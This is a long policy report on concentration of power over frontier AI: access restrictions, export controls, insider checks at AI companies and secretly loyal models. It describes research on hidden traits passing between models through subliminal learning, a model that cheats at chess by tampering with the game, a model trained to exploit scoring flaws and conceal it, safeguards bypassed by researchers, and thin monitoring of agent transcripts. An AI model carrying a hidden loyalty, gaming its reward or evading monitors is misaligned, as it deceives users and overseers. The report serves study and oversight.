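How far open-weight models lag behind developers' internal models is unknown because outsiders cannot test the internal ones. The lag is probably longer than the lag behind released models, since developers use models internally before releasing them. If Anthropic had used a model for two months before selling it, an open-weight model that matched it three months after its release would be five months behind what Anthropic's researchers had. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

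However, companies that publish weights also have internal models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that Moonshot was selling access to the model on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Its staff presumably had the model even earlier. Moonshot may therefore be closer to Anthropic than the release dates suggest, while a university that has to wait for published weights is further behind both.

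Published weights also do not come with the chips to run them. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At these prices, almost anyone can afford to run a capable agent. But a million agents working around the clock need a lot of hardware even if the model is free, so open weights spread the ability to use AI much more widely than the ability to run a large research workforce.

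### Research records that nobody sells

Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because AI companies have "unmatched data" on how their own employees work.

Experiment records show what failed as well as what worked. Suppose nine out of ten promising ideas fail at large scale and each test costs $1 million. A newcomer would spend $10 million, on average, to find one that works. A developer whose agents can search old results avoids paying for the same failures again, while rivals who read only published papers mostly see the successes.

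Training environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A developer can build them from its own research code and past bugs, so that a model trains on the kind of work it will later do inside the company. Anyone can write an environment for ordinary programming, but few people have access to a failed frontier training run that they could build one from.

Logs of staff working with agents record when a researcher corrected the model, rejected its plan or tried something else. Anthropic used similar records to find the 129 research detours for its test of judgement. Such records could also be used to train a model to choose better next steps, which is where people still contribute most. A developer whose staff work with agents all day produces more of this data in the course of normal work.

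Customers also produce useful data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company that publishes weights sees little of what people do with the copies they run themselves.

Nobody has publicly measured how much these records are worth. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months without OpenAI's records, so such records have not been essential so far. Rivals can also hire away a developer's researchers or distil its models. Old logs may lose value if a new model no longer makes the mistakes that staff corrected in the last one. But private records could matter more as agents do more of the work, because an agent can read every log in the company, far more than a new employee would.

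### Concentrated chips, contested models

The evidence that ownership is already concentrated is strongest for chips. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, their share has risen, and no Chinese company owns nearly as much as any of them. Joining them would cost a company tens of billions of dollars, and it would still have to wait for chips and electricity.

The contest among developers is much closer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 174 points, five more than Astra. In May, Epoch AI had equated eight points with about four months of progress, so the new lead was worth roughly two and a half months. Anthropic did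 so despite having used less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But its spending on compute has since been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer could have a much larger lead internally. But the repeated changes at the top make it unlikely that any developer has had a decisive private advantage for long, because it would have had strong commercial reasons to release a better model. That inference will weaken if using the best models for research becomes more profitable than selling access to them.

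Cheap open-weight models make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices or deny people useful AI, and they give smaller groups a starting point for their own research. They do not threaten a leader whose advantage comes from running far more AI systems as researchers than anyone else. Their supply also depends on a few companies continuing to publish expensive models for free.

Competition among closed developers also depends on companies that could gain from ending it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, some from Google, which has a leading AI laboratory of its own. Long contracts protect both developers for now. But if AI systems that do research became valuable enough, Google might earn more by running its own on those chips than by renting the chips to competitors, and it could stop renting them out as the contracts expired.

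## Who may use the strongest models to build AI

A group without its own frontier model can rent one, and almost anyone can buy agents that write training code or run experiments. But the supplier can turn customers away, switch them to a weaker model or end their access, much as a cloud company can refuse to renew a contract for chips. AI companies made nearly all of these decisions themselves until June 2026, when the US government began to make some of them.

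### Terms against building competing models

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban. Such terms are hard to enforce request by request, because a hospital and a rival AI laboratory could ask the same question about speeding up a data-processing program. Anthropic has therefore sometimes cut off a customer's access entirely.

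An early case involved Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool offered Claude. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of the start-up's direct access with less than five days' notice, according to TechCrunch. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of compute. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf offered Claude again after another start-up, Cognition, bought it in July.

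In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that this broke its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI still had its own models and coding agent, but a developer with neither would have lost much more.

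The next month, Anthropic began excluding customers based on who owns them. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Under the new terms, Anthropic refuses any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another excluded country, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI development.

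US law generally lets a company choose its customers. A customer that loses access can negotiate or claim breach of contract, but it has no independent body to appeal to.

### Distillation

A developer that loses direct access may still try to copy the model through accounts under other names. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

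Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, doubts parts of this account. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he writes that Anthropic has published too few facts for outsiders to fully believe its claims, and has not explained why it can't prevent the copying. He suspects that the copiers trick the model into revealing its full written reasoning, which is unusually valuable as training data, and that completely preventing this would make the model less intelligent. If the copiers are only paying for ordinary answers, he has little sympathy for companies that want governments to act against them.

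Anthropic's technical response is to look for patterns across many requests. From June 2026, its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, came with a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to detect distillation. When the classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so anyone trying to copy Fable gets training data from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company also began to keep all business customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Still, a start-up that uses Fable for AI research has to let a company that may be its competitor store a month of its traffic.

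### Releases to selected partners

Developers can also choose not to release a model to the public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. The programme started with a small group in April 2026 and later expanded to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

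Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, but the restriction also prevents customers without access from using the model for AI research, even if their research has nothing to do with security. The approved partners in Glasswing include three very large AI companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their access is for defensive security work, but Google is also one of Anthropic's main rivals in building frontier models.

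In June 2026, Anthropic separated these uses by releasing one underlying model in two forms. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that blocked work in certain fields. This let Anthropic sell the model widely while deciding field by field what customers could do with it. One of the fields it restricted was building frontier AI.

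### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic released both forms on 9 June. The launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and said that users would always learn when Opus 4.8 had taken over. A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic publishes with each major model. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building pre-training pipelines, systems for training across many chips, and AI chips themselves. (LLM stands for large language model.)

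Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and with no notice to the user. According to the original version, as quoted in Interconnects, Anthropic might modify the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity while it ran, or change its behaviour with a small amount of extra training.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI development overall, and particularly about helping developers whose models posed similar risks to its own but might lack comparable safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop people willing to break them.

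Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). This figure makes the restriction look smaller than it was. Very few of Claude's users build frontier models, so the affected traffic could include a large share of the requests that matter for competition in AI.

AI researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. A hidden limit can do more harm to research than an open refusal. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to implement a new training method, and Fable secretly writes a poor version. The experiment fails, and the researcher may abandon a good idea without suspecting the tool.

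Anthropic changed the policy on 11 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and developers connecting directly to the model would see why a request was refused. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and mistakenly refuse fewer requests, so Anthropic chose it to release the model quickly.

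Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop the whole category. A review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, also called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended Anthropic's right to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable, even if Anthropic's motive was partly commercial. The review also called the hidden method a serious mistake.

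Anthropic's researchers had used the model extensively before its release, and no safeguard was meant to stop them from building AI with it. The company judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The restriction is consistent with this judgement, because a tool can speed up researchers considerably without replacing them. But Anthropic had not shown that the help it withheld would be very valuable to a rival.

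The limits probably mattered least to the strongest competitors. OpenAI had its own new model ready two weeks later, and Google was developing Gemini 4. Start-ups and nonprofit laboratories that train large models had no equivalent tool. Anthropic's programmes for vetted users who need fewer safeguards cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes programmes in the same two fields.

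### The US government's orders of June 2026

On 2 June, a week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release, and the two sides would choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it gives no power to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

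Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

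The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the result as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

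Anthropic later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond those that other public models pose, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government has cited its own assessment of the models but has published far less detail. The public evidence on this vulnerability favours Anthropic.

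Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of the best product of a company that Amazon invests in and rents chips to. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. A House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, about this in July. He would neither confirm nor deny it, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

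The limits ended in stages:

- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait.
- On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the administration's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each one. OpenAI named none of them.
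- On 30 June, Commerce lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.
- On 9 July, OpenAI began the general release of Sol after the administration approved it, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Anthropic made concessions to get Fable back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. OpenAI cooperated with the limits on Sol but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access approval should not become "the long-term default".

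The government kept a role in deciding who could use the most restricted models. On 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the administration's approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order. Developers that saw Anthropic's product go offline within hours have good reason to participate.

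### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a normal rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said that this one did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The letter was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

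The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's answer probably does not meet this test, partly because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

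Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract much of what makes the model valuable. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from object code to source code. The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

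Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology, which would justify blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disputed.

The law applies most clearly to the weights, which some Anthropic employees can access but its customers can't. On the strongest reading of the rules, export controls would have little effect on ordinary customers abroad but a large effect on foreign researchers at American AI companies. Rozenshtein warns that the order might have barred some of the people needed to fix the safeguards, and that a lasting ban would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. Citizens and permanent residents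 on Anthropic's staff could keep using the models throughout.

Anthropic contested the order by negotiating, and its models were available again before any court had settled the legal question. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model and its answers are informational material, which the government has less power to restrict. Such cases are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the rules, exempts these decisions from review under the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

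### Renting chips from abroad

In November 2026, the United States restricted access to compute, which outside developers also need. American rules already limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

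This rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because the licence covers the chips, and shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export. The rule is also public and applies to every exporter, whereas the letter named one company.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay would affect far more people than Moonshot's own customers, because open-weight models would fall further behind the best closed models between releases. If each new Kimi started 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other company released a better open-weight model, doubling the interval from six months to a year would increase the average lag from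 about five months to about eight. With less compute, Moonshot might also start further behind each time.

### Who decided, and who could object

| Restriction | Who decided | Basis | Who lost access | Way to contest it | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic | Choice of customers; terms of service | Windsurf for about a month; OpenAI, except for benchmarking and safety tests | Negotiation or a contract claim | Unaffected |
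| Chinese-owned customers | Anthropic | Terms of service | Companies with majority owners in excluded countries | Negotiation or a contract claim | Unaffected |
| Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon | The developers; for Mythos, reportedly also the administration from July | Choice of customers; government approval described as voluntary | Everyone outside the partner lists | No independent appeal | Unaffected |
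| Fable 5's limits on AI development | Anthropic | Terms of service, enforced by software | Anyone whose request is flagged, who gets Opus 4.8 instead | Complaints ended the secrecy but not the limits | Unaffected |
| Letter of 12 June | Commerce Department | Export-control law | Foreign nationals by order; all customers in practice | Licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit | Barred for foreign staff only |
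| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | The administration, with OpenAI's agreement | A request, alongside the June executive order | Everyone except about 20 customers | Negotiation | Unaffected |
| Remote-chip rule | Commerce Department | Export-control law | Chinese companies whose suppliers have no licence | Licence application | Does not apply to models |

Of the restrictions on models, only the June letter also bound people inside the developer. Under all the others, the company's researchers could keep using the model to build the next one while outsiders waited. A wait of two or three weeks makes little difference. If it grew to several months while research was accelerating, the developer could get a generation of models ahead of everyone who depends on public releases.

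### Protecting the public or the leaders

The case for restricting a model is strongest when it could be used for cyberattacks. A model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software gives an attacker skills that few people have, and defenders need time to repair those flaws before attackers get such a model. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 matched it. Outsiders such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test whether a model is dangerous in this way, so people can accept this argument without trusting the developer's motives.

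For AI research, the security argument is less direct. Anthropic fears that a rival will use Claude to build a powerful model and release it without good safeguards. This could happen, and it would be irresponsible for a developer with that fear to ignore it. But the harm depends on what the rival does later, so testing Claude can't establish how likely it is. The limits also treat careless and careful developers alike. Anthropic gains commercially from them whether or not it is right about the danger.

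Lambert saw the June limits as mainly protecting Anthropic's competitive position, and found the secrecy hard to reconcile with the company's open handling of cybersecurity and biology. Even after the reversal, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that a company's ability to treat users this way and still lead the market was a sign of concentrated power. He also worries about safety, because researchers outside the few frontier developers help the public understand AI, and they can do less of this with weaker tools than the companies they study.

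Government approval takes the decision away from a company with a commercial interest, but officials also have interests of their own. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the military use of AI, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

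Approved lists also tend to favour large organisations. A bank or a cloud company has security staff, lawyers and contacts in Washington, while a university group or a new start-up may have none of these. The officials who draw up the lists gain too, since Anthropic has promised them access to important models before the public. Each of these choices can be reasonable on its own, since a large cloud company protects more people than a start-up, but together they give the best tools first to the organisations that already have the most power.

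*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the events of June led many businesses and governments to speed up their search for AI that nobody else can switch off. Open-weight models meet that need, but the best ones come from Chinese developers, and the November rule threatens those developers' access to the chips they use to train the next models.

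## Who can check or secretly change models inside an AI company

Most of the restrictions in the previous section did not apply to the developer's own researchers, so it matters who can stop those researchers or the executives who direct them. Employees have been an important check so far, alongside boards, shareholders and the law. These checks matter most for changes that outsiders would never see, such as training a model to secretly serve one person.

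### How employees limit their leaders

An executive can't easily alter a frontier model alone. Suppose the head of Alder, the made-up developer from the first section, wants its agent to favour her other companies when it advises customers. Someone has to build the training data and run the training, and others review the code and test the result. Any of them can refuse, argue, resign, or tell the board, a regulator or a journalist.

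A plan is hard to keep secret when many people know about it. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that everyone stays silent is about 86% with three people but only 8% with 50. These figures are a rough guide, because colleagues influence each other's decisions.

In the best-known case of staff using their power at an AI company, they protected its leader. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors left. The staff, many of whom had valuable shares to lose, had overruled the board responsible for supervising him.

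More recent cases involve people leaving in protest. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged other safety-minded staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

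Resigning can draw public attention, as Coxon's departure did, but someone who has left can't object to the next training run. If the most worried employees all leave, those who stay may be less likely to refuse anything. Staff can also protest without resigning, as many of the 1,100 people who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July did.

Employers can use the threat of financial loss to discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

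### How automation weakens the check

Automating AI research could remove much of this check even if nobody intends it. Engineers at frontier developers are very expensive, and they slow down work that agents could do without them. A company that keeps them involved out of loyalty or caution may fall behind one that doesn't. Even without dismissing anyone, managers can let agents take over the important work until only a few people know what the company is doing.

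Outsiders would then also know less, because journalists and regulators learn a lot from employees. If agents also analyse the logs and write the incident reports, the board depends on those agents and on whoever instructs them.

A company run by very few people is also easier to take over. A politician or a foreign intelligence service can threaten or bribe three executives more easily than three hundred engineers, and a government that seized a fully automated AI company would not need the engineers' cooperation. So the executives who first gain this power may not keep it. Even a well-meaning leader could push through a reckless plan if their only remaining advisers are AI systems that flatter them.

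*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes how much work AI companies have handed to AI agents. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents were logging 5.7 workdays for every human workday as of November. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and safety reviewers read about 50 of them. The software flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the reviewers read roughly one in every one to two million. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, so people check a larger share than this. Decisions have changed least, and people still approve releases.

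Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the research will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to recognise problems. An engineer who no longer understands the training code can't tell whether someone has tampered with it.

Automation could also improve oversight. AI agents could audit code, check what executives tell the board and report wrongdoing, on a scale no human staff could match. A company may also hire more people for a time, because automation can make each employee more productive and so worth more to it, and it may create new jobs in oversight and in choosing research directions. Leaders might also hold back from gathering power because they fear that someone else will seize it.

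The hiring effect probably won't last long in frontier research, since AI could fill most of the new jobs too. AI auditors are more promising, but their value depends on who controls them. If the head of Alder can rewrite an AI auditor's instructions, that auditor protects the company much less than an engineer who can call a journalist.

If OpenAI's work had been automated in 2023, the board's dismissal of Sam Altman might have stood, because a mass walkout would have done the company little harm. Automation strengthens whoever has formal authority over the systems, which may be a board, a founder or a government.

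### Boards, trusts and whistleblower law

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But the two boards had almost the same members at first, so the foundation was not a very independent check. The power to halt releases also does little about a model already in use inside the company.

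Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the terms it published in 2023, the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without their consent. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added public shareholders and legal duties to disclose important information to investors.

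Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Other shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. DeepMind negotiated for years for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. But a large public company has many lawyers, auditors and managers outside its AI laboratory who might object to a secret project if they heard about it.

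Directors can act only on what they know, and they could easily miss a change to an internal model. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, later said that the board had learned even of ChatGPT's public launch from Twitter.

Since January 2026, a California law has barred large frontier developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, so it might not cover a model that quietly steers business towards an executive's friends. The protection also depends on an employee noticing the problem.

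### What a secret loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) proposes research on models with secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the "principal", without telling its users, operators or auditors. A model with a narrow loyalty might give one fixed response to a code word, while one with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the principal in every task and choose how to do so.

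In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said nobody had intended this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the case to show what undisclosed favouritism can look like in a product. The case suggests that outsiders can catch favouritism when a model shows its steps, as Grok did, though deliberate favouritism would presumably be harder to see.

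A model needs considerable skill to serve someone well without being detected. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness needed for the broadest kind of secret loyalty, but might gain them soon. Simple hidden triggers are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the likely attackers, along with states, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents.

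*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that company leaders and states are the greatest concern. Senior executives have access to training systems and model versions without safeguards, and automation will probably replace them last. Forethought's *AI enabled coups*, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, also treats AI loyalty to such leaders as a central worry.

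### How a model could pass a trait to its successor

Once AI systems build other AI systems, a hidden loyalty could pass from one model to the next. Suppose one of Alder's agents has a hidden preference for a certain politician and helps build the next agent. The first agent could pass this preference on through the code it writes, the training data it produces or the grades it gives.

An agent that writes training code can affect what its successor learns. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could similarly insert a hidden flaw into every new version of itself, even if the source code was clean. Roesner and Kohno found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) that contamination of self-modifying coding agents often persisted in later versions, though their attacks did not always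 work.

The route through training data has more steps. The agent writes examples, filters remove the bad ones, and the new model trains on the rest. The new model may still pick up the preference, because experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that examples can pass it on even when it doesn't show in the text.

In the original 2025 experiments, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded between 23% and 38% of the answers for breaking the format, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. This training data contained only numbers, but the student often came to favour owls too. Nief, Fu and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

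The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same base model. It did not appear between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, for example. Models that a developer refines from one base model meet this condition, but a model pre-trained from scratch might not. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training data covered a broad range of subjects.

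A loyalty is much more complex than a love of owls, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex behaviour in *Beyond Owls*. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. They trained another student on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. That student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

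The students in both tests learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. A developer has these probabilities for its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tested the French rule instead of a loyalty because loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably. Like a loyalty, the rule stays hidden until a particular condition arises.

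*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of a small Qwen model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, a relative loss of about 10% per generation after the first step. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The three chains of models tested may be unusually favourable, since the researchers picked two of the three teachers for having more data that passed the filter.

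In the same experiment, Vo and colleagues also removed the model's standard opening instructions. The tenth-generation students then stopped mentioning owls altogether, but measurements inside the models still showed the trait. An auditor who tested only behaviour could therefore pass a model that would act differently under other instructions.

Nief and colleagues see this sensitivity as a weakness and call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour. In their experiments, the preference generally weakened or disappeared when the instructions in testing differed from those in training. It also disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less computing power and trains only a small addition to the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also questions the usual tests, because they can't distinguish a student that has acquired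 the preference from one that has acquired only the idea of the thing preferred. For example, a model might often mention a politician without acting in his interests.

The third route is through grades, where a judge model scores a student's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The students received no text from the judge, but in 17 of 46 valid experiments their preferences shifted detectably towards its animal. The shifts were small. In one example, the relative likelihood of two animal names changed by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges that belonged to a different model family, so a developer could lower this risk by using another company's model as a judge.

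Nobody has publicly shown a loyalty passing from one frontier model to its successor. Apart from the early tests on GPT models, these experiments used models with 1 billion to 35 billion parameters, and usually one narrow round of training. Frontier developers mix data from many sources and train in several stages, which could dilute or erase a trait. The large amount of data also makes it harder to find where a trait came from.

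### How well auditors find hidden aims

In an exercise led by Anthropic in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

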